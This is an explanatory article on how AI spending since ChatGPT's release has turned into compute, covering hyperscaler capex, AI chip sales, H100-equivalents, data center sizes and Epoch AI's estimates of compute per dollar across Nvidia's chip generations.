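# AI spending and delivered compute after ChatGPT

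## What it means for money to turn into compute

AI developers train their models on specialized chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, which multiply and add numbers. The amount of arithmetic used to train a model is called its training compute. Developers who use more of it have generally got better models, and they pay heavily for it.

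After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the industry's bill rose steeply. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, known as the hyperscalers, are among the largest owners of data centers. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, came to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. It had grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. (The institute, a nonprofit, is the origin of most public figures on this subject.)

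The usual estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That single rate covers the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, although one would expect such a surge to show up in the models. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in 2024, it could neither establish one nor rule one out.

Growth in capex and the fivefold trend in training compute are not directly comparable, since capex covers everything that five very large companies build, while the trend describes a handful of training runs that started out cheap. Still, it is puzzling that the trend did not steepen when spending rose. Either the new money went to something other than frontier training runs, or it bought less compute per dollar than before.

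### Operations, chips and owners

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. One Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Nvidia specifications cited in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need 58 days for a run of that size. They never reach full speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Training runs achieve between 20% and 70% of peak speed, a share called utilization. At 35% utilization, the same run would take 167 days.

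To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method compares chips by their specifications, and two chips with the same score can perform quite differently on real workloads.

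Chips are used for more than training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and it eventually ends for any given model. Serving a model, also called inference, means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request, and it continues as long as the model has users. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become products. A frontier training run is the final training of a model that ranks among the most compute-intensive of its time. A company can therefore buy a million chips and keep them busy with other work without adding to the fivefold trend.

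Nor do the developers own most of the hardware. The hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and they rent part of it to others. A buyer pays for a chip at once and spreads the price over its working life, a step that accountants call amortization. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the simplest formulas for both cases:

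- Buying: hardware cost of a run = (training time ÷ working life) × number of chips × price per chip
- Renting: cost of a run = training time × number of chips × hourly rent per chip

A chip that costs $30,000 and works for two years, or 17,520 hours, costs its owner $1.71 an hour before electricity. A cloud company that keeps 40% of its price as profit, the margin Epoch AI assumed in its hardware study, would charge $2.85 for the same hour, which delivers the same FLOP. The chip's cost also appears in two companies' accounts, first in the hyperscaler's capex when it buys the chip and then for years in the expenses of the developer who rents it, so adding the two together counts the money twice.

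Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready for installation, which may be some time before anyone switches them on. "Delivered compute" can therefore mean chips sold, chips running or FLOP in a training run, and the same spending can yield a lot by one of these measures and little by another.

### Spending times compute per dollar

All of the comparisons rest on one identity:

compute = dollars × compute per dollar

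It is true by definition, since compute per dollar is just compute divided by dollars. It becomes useful when the quantities grow, because the growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI has the cost of frontier training rising 3.5-fold a year alongside the fivefold rise in compute. Five divided by 3.5 is 1.43, so developers must have got about 43% more compute for each dollar every year:

3.5 × 1.43 ≈ 5

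Percentage increases can't simply be added. Here 250% more dollars and 43% more compute per dollar make 400% more compute, not 293%. Much of the literature works in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, because logarithms can be added. In those units the example is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 OOM a year. Spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to bigger budgets and a smaller part to better hardware.

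The 43% figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is fourfold to sixfold a year, so with costs growing 3.5-fold, the implied annual improvement in compute per dollar could be anywhere from 14% to 71%. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Combined with fivefold compute growth, that would mean compute per dollar more than doubled every year, which is much faster than chips have improved. The calculation is valid only if both growth rates describe the same models over the same years.

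A better way to learn about compute per dollar is to measure its parts. Epoch AI's cost study breaks it into three:

FLOP per dollar = price-performance × utilization × working life in seconds

Price-performance is the computing speed bought per dollar of chips, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. An H100 at $30,000, Epoch AI's price for 2023, provides 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. At 35% utilization over two years, each dollar yields about 7×10^17 FLOP. A higher chip price, lower utilization or earlier replacement would reduce that number. This calculation includes only the cost of the chips, not the cables, switches and buildings around them.

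To cover total AI spending rather than the cost of one run, the identity also needs to include the share of spending that goes to frontier runs. If total spending triples while that share halves, spending on frontier runs grows by only 50%. Training compute could then grow no faster than before, even though every chip was good value.

### A change of level and a change of growth rate

High prices can limit compute in two ways that people easily confuse. Suppose that spending grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.43-fold, so compute grows fivefold. In the first case, the price of compute jumps once by 50% in the second year. The jump is never reversed, but compute per dollar keeps improving at the usual rate from the new level. In the second case, the price doesn't jump, but compute per dollar permanently stops improving in the second year.

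| Year | Nothing goes wrong | One-off 50% price rise in year 2 | No improvement from year 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 125 | 83 | 61 |
| 4 | 625 | 417 | 214 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2,083 | 750 |

In year 2, a one-time price jump and an end to improvement look nearly the same, with the jump slightly worse, but they diverge quickly after that. The jump leaves compute permanently a third below its old path, but growth returns to fivefold a year, so the buyer reaches each later milestone only about three months late. With no further improvement, growth stays at 3.5-fold a year, and by year 5 compute is less than a quarter of what it would have been.

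On a logarithmic chart, the price jump moves the line down slightly without changing its slope, while the end of improvement changes the slope permanently. A drop by a factor of 1.5 is easy to miss because estimates of the compute in a single run are rough. Epoch AI allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction when it fitted its cost trends. A company that doubles its training budget once and then returns to its old rate of increase also shifts its line without changing the slope, but upward.

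### The usual rate before 2022

Whether money has turned into compute unusually badly depends on how quickly compute per dollar usually improves. The main evidence is a 2022 Epoch AI study of the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval from 2.24 to 2.72. It rose faster for GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning and more slowly for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in November 2023 with newer machine-learning chips and got nearly the same result.

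| Estimate | Chips | Doubling time | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs | 2.46 years | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 40% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best-value GPU of each month | 2.95 years | 26% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning chips | 2.1 years | 39% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | General GPUs | 2.5 years | 32% |

The 2022 team chose about 2.5 years as the best single estimate of the doubling time. They suspected that machine-learning GPUs had improved faster partly because laboratories switched to better GPU models over time, which would reflect purchasing choices more than technological progress. Those choices still affect how much compute AI money bought, so a doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, or growth of 32% to 41% a year, is a fair historical baseline.

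Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, a chart built on Epoch AI's hardware data, follows the usual conventions. It divides a chip's peak speed on 32-bit numbers by its inflation-adjusted purchase price, leaving out electricity and cooling. The 32-bit measure also excludes a gain from the late 2010s, when AI developers moved to 16-bit numbers and to chips with special circuits for them. Epoch AI estimates that this gave a speedup of roughly ten times. Buyers who switched got more compute per dollar in those years than the 32-bit figures suggest, but this was a one-time gain.

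Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) later tracked Nvidia's data center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, leaving out gaming cards and other makers' chips. They criticize earlier work, including Epoch AI's, for putting the special circuits in a separate series, and they use a single combined series instead. Performance per dollar rose 31% a year on 32-bit numbers and 41% on 16-bit numbers, almost exactly the two ends of the baseline. The agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, since the team took some of its prices from Epoch AI. Their series also runs past 2022, and it slightly understates the gain because it isn't adjusted for inflation.

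The MIT data also show that chip prices can rise while compute gets cheaper. Release prices rose about 15% a year over the period, while 16-bit speed rose 62% a year. Speed per dollar therefore rose about 41% a year (1.62 / 1.15 ≈ 1.41).

The spending side of the identity has a weaker baseline. In its January 2023 cost study, Epoch AI estimated the compute cost of the final training run for 124 machine-learning systems published between 2009 and 2022. Costs grew by 0.49 OOM a year, or about threefold, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 0.56. Subtracting the growth in price-performance (0.12 OOM a year) from the growth in compute (0.7) gives a similar figure, 0.58. This doesn't independently confirm the hardware trend, because the study's main method assumed that price-performance doubled every 2.5 years. A second method used the prices of the actual Nvidia chips in 48 of the systems and gave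 0.44.

Costs for the largest systems had grown more slowly, by about 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6-fold) a year since 2015. That estimate is based on only 25 systems, and two very expensive game-playing programs from 2017 flattened the trend, so the growth of frontier budgets before ChatGPT is quite uncertain. The rate at which chips were getting cheaper is much better established and is therefore a firmer standard for judging what came after.

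The cost study also found that Nvidia's data center chips offered, on average, 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the trend for all GPUs, probably because Nvidia charged a large premium for them. AI developers also paid this premium before the boom, so it would explain a drop in compute per dollar only if it grew.

### What would count as divergence

At the baseline rate, compute per dollar should have grown threefold to fourfold from November 2022 to November 2026. If it grew by clearly less, it improved more slowly than before. If it fell, buyers got less compute for each dollar than they had before the boom, which is a much stronger claim and needs separate evidence. Neither claim follows from a higher chip price or from a company spending its new money on serving customers.

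The comparison has to span at least one change of chip generation, because improvement is uneven. Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance has improved by 49% a year on average since 2023, but by only 6% a year until mid-2024. The comparison also has to use the same kind of spending throughout. The baseline covers only the price of chips, and a developer whose chips improve at the usual rate may still get less compute per dollar overall if memory, networks, buildings or idle time account for a growing share of spending.

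## How fast spending and compute have grown since 2022

"AI spending" can mean the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, all buyers' total spending on AI chips, or what a developer such as OpenAI spends on compute. These sums overlap and have grown at very different rates, so the result of comparing spending with compute depends heavily on which measure of each is used.

### Hyperscaler capex

Capex is the best documented of these sums because public companies have to report it, but they define it differently. On earnings calls, Microsoft includes servers acquired through finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), Meta includes its repayments on such leases, and Alphabet and Oracle give only cash spending. Epoch AI therefore used the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adding each company's cash payments for property, plant and equipment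 to the assets it newly obtained under finance leases. An exponential fit to the totals from the second quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2025 gives growth of 72% a year, with a 90% interval from 66% to 78%.

The series leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rental, so it understates what the companies have committed to. For Meta and Oracle, Epoch AI had to infer new finance leases from the balance sheet. A more serious gap is that none of the five companies reports how much of its capex goes to AI. Executives attribute the growth to AI, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* traces a recent $68 billion addition to Microsoft's physical assets to AI-related purchases, but Amazon's total also includes spending on its retail business.

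Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* separately arrives at similar figures for the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, with $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, a rise of 66%. CIO Dive, citing the firm Synergy Research Group, reported much faster growth, with hyperscaler infrastructure spending nearly tripling in a year to $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The $142 billion is plausible, but the growth rate is hard to believe. It implies that hyperscalers spent about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2024, when the four largest companies alone averaged $63 billion a quarter that year.

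Epoch AI's filings data start in 2022, so they give no growth rate for the years before ChatGPT. A rough substitute is the same five companies' share of all capital expenditure in the S&P 500. That share rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), and analysts expect it to reach 52% by 2028.

In February 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies would spend $770 billion that year if the trend continued, but noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to somewhat less. Plans have since grown. By October, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Those plans total as much as $740 billion without Oracle, 78% more than Platformonomics' total for the same four companies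 in 2025, so capex has not slowed so far. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that, in the third quarter of 2026, the five companies' cash capex would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses bring in. They would then need savings or outside money to keep building.

### Chip purchases and developers' budgets

Spending on AI chips grew faster than capex. Nvidia's data center revenue, which also includes networking equipment, was $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, almost all of it earned before buyers could react to ChatGPT. It grew 3.2-fold to $47.5 billion the next year, then 2.4-fold to $115.3 billion the year after. In the first nine months of the following fiscal year it was $131.4 billion, according to figures Epoch AI took from Nvidia's reports.

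Figures for other makers' chips have to come from estimates. In the January 2026 release of Epoch AI's chip-sales data, quarterly purchases add up to $2.8 billion in the last quarter of 2022 and $12.6 billion a year later, a 4.5-fold increase. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, purchases rose 1.8-fold, from $28.9 billion to $51.2 billion. By then chip purchases were growing only slightly faster than capex.

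AI chip sales could grow so much faster than hyperscaler capex in 2023 because they started small. Worldwide AI chip sales were worth less than a tenth of hyperscaler capex at the end of 2022 and more than a third by the third quarter of 2025. This comparison is rough because the hyperscalers don't buy all the chips. A company can shift its budget from ordinary servers and warehouses to AI chips much faster than it can expand the whole budget, but it can only make that shift once. The discussion of cluster costs takes up how much of the later capex went to memory and buildings.

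Developers' own budgets have grown fastest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures cover research and serving customers as well as training, and they begin after ChatGPT's release. The closest thing to a longer record is the cost of frontier training runs, which has grown an estimated 3.5-fold a year.

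### Fear of falling behind, or customers waiting

Some executives have said they were spending to avoid falling behind competitors. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater for Alphabet than the risk of investing too much. He added that the company could find other uses for the infrastructure if it overbuilt. In a Bloomberg interview the same month, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceded that many companies might be overbuilding. He still thought their decisions were rational, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

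On this account, capex is like insurance, and how much each company spends depends on what its rivals spend. These statements are somewhat more credible than the usual talk of opportunity, because admitting to possible waste is unlikely to reassure shareholders. Executives do still have an interest in describing such high spending as prudent.

The rival explanation is that customers wanted more than the companies could supply. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that suggests demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that customers had taken up all the capacity of its roughly 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet's Sundar Pichai also cited better search products and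 faster software development as benefits inside the company.

Revenue gives less support to the idea that demand is driving the spending. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* shows from company filings that the five hyperscalers' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. But the figures cover all of each company's revenue, including Amazon's retail sales and Google's advertising, so they could easily hide rapid growth in AI sales. Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so its owner has to commit the money long before the customers arrive.

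That delay makes the two motives hard to separate. The 2024 statements came when the companies were ordering capacity for customers they only hoped to have, while the evidence of a token shortage is from 2026. Fear of falling behind probably explains the early commitments better than demand does, and demand explains why the companies kept raising them.

### Chips sold

The broadest measure of delivered compute is the total computing power of all AI chips sold. For the years before ChatGPT, the best evidence covers only Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2024.

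The computing power of the chips sold each quarter then grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Buyers took delivery of about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later. That 5.9-fold increase is the product of a 3.1-fold rise in the number of chips and a 1.9-fold rise in their average speed, as the H100 replaced its predecessor, the A100.

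Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant. Nvidia was between chip generations and had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips as of the quarter that ended in July. Google's chips partly filled the gap. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

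In January 2026, Epoch AI had published a different number for what sounds like the same thing. It put the growth of total available computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. That figure came from a single line through quarterly sales from 2022 to 2025, so it averages three unlike periods:

- In 2022 sales grew slowly, from about 71,000 H100-equivalents in the second quarter to 91,000 in the fourth.
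- In 2023 they grew almost sixfold.
- From 2024 on they grew by a factor of two and a half to three a year.

The October 2026 analysis separates 2023 from later years, which shows that the current rate is lower. A smaller problem is that the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, when they supplied a fourth of that quarter's computing power. Part of the jump from late 2023 to early 2024 therefore comes from the wider coverage, although Epoch AI expects this to have a minimal effect on its fitted rate.

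The surge has different timing in the older series of Nvidia's installed chips, where the stock grew about 2.6-fold in 2022, only 1.7-fold in 2023 and 2.7-fold in 2024. Part of the difference arises because a stock includes earlier years' chips, so it always grows more steadily than sales. But the older series also has only about half as many H100-class chips in late 2023 as the newer one. The newer series' timing fits Nvidia's accounts better, since the company's data center revenue more than tripled in the year to January 2024. Even so, the exact figure of sixfold is uncertain.

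Peak speed is a reasonable measure of chips for training, which is mostly arithmetic, but serving a model depends more on memory and on communication between chips. Accounting for this, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. H100-equivalents therefore understate how much buyers got for their money when they wanted chips for serving customers.

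### Chips running

Chips add computing capacity only once they are installed in a building with cooling and electricity. OpenAI has the clearest record of running chips because it has disclosed its capacity in units of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia sold that year, after some delay.

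OpenAI's growth is atypical. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and the compute installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024.

Good testimony indicates that some chips have sat idle for lack of power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that his main problem was no longer the supply of chips but a shortage of powered buildings to put them in, and that he could end up with chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. He didn't say how many. In a personal blog post, *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, Alderson estimates that a finished chip takes at least a month to come online even in ideal conditions. He also says that liquid cooling has delayed Nvidia's newer systems, but he relies partly on rumors of leaks and overheating.

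It is also unclear how many of Amazon's chips were running. The company said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or switched on. Epoch AI estimated, largely from satellite images, that about 1 million were online at two large campuses at the end of 2025. The rest may have been running elsewhere or waiting to be connected. Most of them were probably running, since Amazon also said that its customers had taken up all the capacity.

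If the stock of chips sold triples every year and each chip starts running three months after it is sold, 76% of the chips sold are running at any moment. With a six-month delay, the share is 58%. A constant delay doesn't affect growth, but a lengthening one slows it. If the delay grew from three months to six over a year, running compute would rise 2.3-fold that year instead of threefold. The power shortage could therefore account for a year or so of disappointing growth, but the delay would have to keep lengthening to hold growth down for longer.

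### The largest site and the largest run

Training a frontier model takes many chips that can work together, so the size of the largest data center is a better guide to the scale of frontier runs than the world's total compute. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, became the largest in June 2025 with 300,000 and was the largest again in March 2026 with 690,000. By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1.5 million. Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028.

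Frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the five most compute-intensive models at any time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models, a broader group than frontier language models.

Training compute can grow faster than the largest site, because the size of a run also depends on how long it lasts, what share of the site it occupies and how well it uses the chips. Their combined effect would have to grow by about 50% a year to turn 3.3-fold annual growth into fivefold. Developers have been training for longer, and they can spread a run over several sites.

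The fivefold trend is less certain for the most recent period. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the trend had continued, a run five times as large would have followed a year later. Developers publish little about their newest models, so such a run may well have happened without being recorded. There was certainly enough hardware. At 35% utilization, the chips now in Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 11 days.

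### Dollars and compute side by side

The table pairs each kind of spending with the compute measure nearest to it. All figures are growth factors per year.

| What grew | Period | Dollars | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold per quarter | Q4 2022 to Q4 2023 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Hyperscaler capex; world stock of AI compute | 2023–2025; 2025 only | 1.7 | 3 |
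| OpenAI's compute spending; its running chips | to 2026; end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest data center | since August 2024 | – | 3.3 |
| Frontier training run | since 2020 | 3.5 | 5 |

Compute grew faster than spending in every row that has both. The third row is the loosest match because capex covers more than AI and the row compares yearly spending with an accumulated stock of chips. At this level of detail, there is no sign that the money failed to buy compute.

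The first row shows that total compute did accelerate after ChatGPT. Chip sales had been growing a little over twofold a year, about as fast as Nvidia's installed base, and then grew almost sixfold in 2023. Only the compute used in frontier training runs kept to its earlier trend. It had been growing fivefold a year since well before the boom, more than twice as fast as the chip stock, and growth in the rest of the industry's purchases briefly matched that pace in 2023.

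Sales growth has since fallen back to 2.5-fold, while the estimated trend for frontier runs has stayed at fivefold. Frontier runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it. Whether they have done so depends on who uses the compute and for what.

### How far the chip figures can be trusted

One might hope to use the first two rows to measure how much compute a dollar bought. Unfortunately, they partly assume the answer. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI starts from the company's revenue, divides it among chip models with the help of Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

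chips sold = revenue ÷ assumed price

compute sold = chips sold × speed per chip

Epoch AI derives compute sold from revenue and an assumed price per chip, so dividing compute by revenue cancels out the revenue and leaves the speed per chip divided by the assumed price. The speed comes from a specification sheet, so the price is the only uncertain quantity. If Nvidia charged 20% more than analysts believed, the data would show too many chips and miss the fall in compute per dollar.

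The dollar column is also flawed because Epoch AI's January 2026 table values every H100 at $25,000, whatever the year. To count H100s sold in 2023, Epoch AI had assumed an average price of about $30,700, with a range from $27,000 to $35,000. If the prices from that model for 2022 and 2023 replace the flat price and the chip counts stay the same, chip spending grows 5.0-fold in 2023 instead of 4.5-fold, and the apparent improvement in compute per dollar that year drops from 32% to about 16%.

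Most of the other makers' figures have the same structure. For Google's chips, Epoch AI estimates what Google paid Broadcom and divides it by a price per chip estimated from production costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that a January 2026 revision to the mix of Google chip models raised estimated computing power by 36% and estimated cost by less than 3%. In a calculation of compute per dollar, that revision would have appeared as a large gain for buyers.

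The estimates for Amazon's and Huawei's chips are exceptions because they start from the number of chips. This avoids the circularity, but the estimates can still be wrong. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon later disclosed 1.4 million. The January table still contains the higher estimate, though Trainium2 makes up only a tenth of the computing power it lists for the third quarter of 2025.

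Nvidia has provided one useful outside check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the equivalent of 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, both excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence because You and colleagues adjusted the model after a bug fix pushed its count above Nvidia's number. They raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back down. The Blackwell estimate, which is 15% too low, is the fairer test. Weighted by speed, the model's total for the two generations is about 7% below the one implied by Huang's figures.

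Errors of that size can't have produced the 2023 surge. Growth that year would fall from 5.9-fold to the earlier 2.3-fold only if buyers had paid an average of at least $79,000 per H100. The highest street price Epoch AI found was $69,000, for the version sold in China, and it considered that price almost certainly unrepresentative. The later slowdown to 2.5-fold is similarly robust to such errors.

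Growth in compute per dollar is harder to measure. It has historically improved by 32% to 41% a year, and a 20% error in one year's price can hide more than half of that. Epoch AI gives most of its chip counts a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction. Capex, OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts and the size of the largest sites don't depend on assumed chip prices, but none of them gives the price of a unit of compute, so evidence for that has to come from what buyers actually paid.

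## How much computing power a dollar of chips buys

The most direct evidence on what buyers got for their money is a series that Epoch AI published in 2026. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

### How the series works

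A chip can process more numbers per second when each number is stored in fewer bits (binary digits), but the numbers are less precise. To compare chips that use different numbers of bits, the series multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.6×10^16 bit-operations per second. It performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so the result is about the same.

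Each chip gets one representative price, roughly what buyers were paying when it began to ship in volume. That price covers the chip and its memory but not the server around it. The H100 is the exception, with prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI then converts each quarter's spending to constant 2025 dollars. The formula for a quarter is:

compute per dollar = Σ (speed of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

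The result is an average of the chips' performance per dollar, weighted by spending. It can therefore rise when buyers switch to better-value chips, even if no chip gets faster or cheaper.

Compute per dollar rose from about 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4×10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to all 12 quarters grows 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. But growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then compute per dollar roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

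The fitted line is steeper than a line drawn from the first quarter to the last because the slow period came first. The line between those two quarters rises 40% a year, near the top of the historical range of 32% to 41%. Over the full three years, chips seem to have become cheaper per unit of compute at about the usual rate.

### Spending and compute, year by year

Epoch AI also lists spending and performance per dollar for the main chips in each quarter, and multiplying the two gives the compute that buyers obtained. One unit is the compute of about 38,500 H100s, the number that $1 billion bought at the 2025 price. In the last quarter of 2023, for example, buyers spent $13.4 billion on H100s, which had a performance per dollar of 0.82 (where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price), and so obtained 11.0 units. The A100 and all other chips added 2.9 units, for a total of 13.9 units on spending of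 $15.5 billion.

The same calculation for other quarters gives these growth factors:

| Period | Spending | Compute | Compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.44 |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.80 |
| Whole period | 15.9 | 40.3 | 2.54 |

By the end of 2023, buyers were spending four times as much on chips as at the start of the year and getting four times as much compute, so compute per dollar had barely changed. Had it grown at its historical rate over those nine months, the same spending would have bought 5.1 to 5.3 times as much compute as at the start of the year.

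Compute per dollar fell slightly during 2023, mainly because most of the new money went to Nvidia, the more expensive supplier. Google's chips, which cost Google far less for the same speed, dropped from 15% of all spending to 8%, according to the unit counts in Epoch AI's January 2026 data. Compute per dollar rose 9% among Nvidia's A100s and H100s by the end of the year, because the H100 was better value than the A100 it replaced.

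More than half of the 2024 improvement came in the fourth quarter. Compute per dollar rose by 16% between the end of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then by another 25% in the fourth, when the first Blackwell chips arrived. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 also contributed, supplying 15% of that quarter's compute for 4% of its spending.

Spending grew only 1.6-fold in 2025. Unlike in 2023, the increase in computing power per dollar contributed more to the growth in compute than the increase in spending did.

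### Why the gains come in steps

A chip's peak speed doesn't change after launch, and Epoch AI estimates that even the H100's price fell by only 13% in two years. Most of the improvement in computing power per dollar therefore comes from new generations of chips, and it happens gradually as they make up a larger share of purchases.

The table shows the prices and speeds of four Nvidia chips. The two main Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, usually come as the GB200 and GB300, which each combine two chips of the same type with a general-purpose processor. A standard rack holds 72 Blackwell chips.

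| Chip | First shipped | Price | Speed at 8 bits (H100 = 1) | Bit-operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | 0.63–0.65 |
| H100 | late 2022 | $30,000, later $26,000 | 1 | 0.80–1.00 |
| GB200 | late 2024 | $37,000 | 2.53 | 1.72–1.76 |
| GB300 | mid-2025 | $43,000 | 2.53 | 2.30–2.33 |

The last column varies within a generation because of inflation and, for the H100, because of its lower assumed price in later years.

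In 2023, an H100 was 3.2 times as fast as an A100 and cost 2.5 times as much, so each dollar bought about 27% more computing power. Chips had typically gained more than that per dollar in one year, and the H100 arrived more than two years after the A100. The GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and cost only 32% more than the H100 did in 2024, so each dollar bought 1.9 times as much computing power. The flat period was therefore partly a result of Nvidia's pricing, because the H100's higher price offset most of its gain in speed.

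Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 47% a quarter later and 79% at the end of 2025. By then the switch to Blackwell was nearly complete, and compute per dollar rose by just 2% in the final quarter. Growth was probably slow again in the first half of 2026, because sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, had not yet begun.

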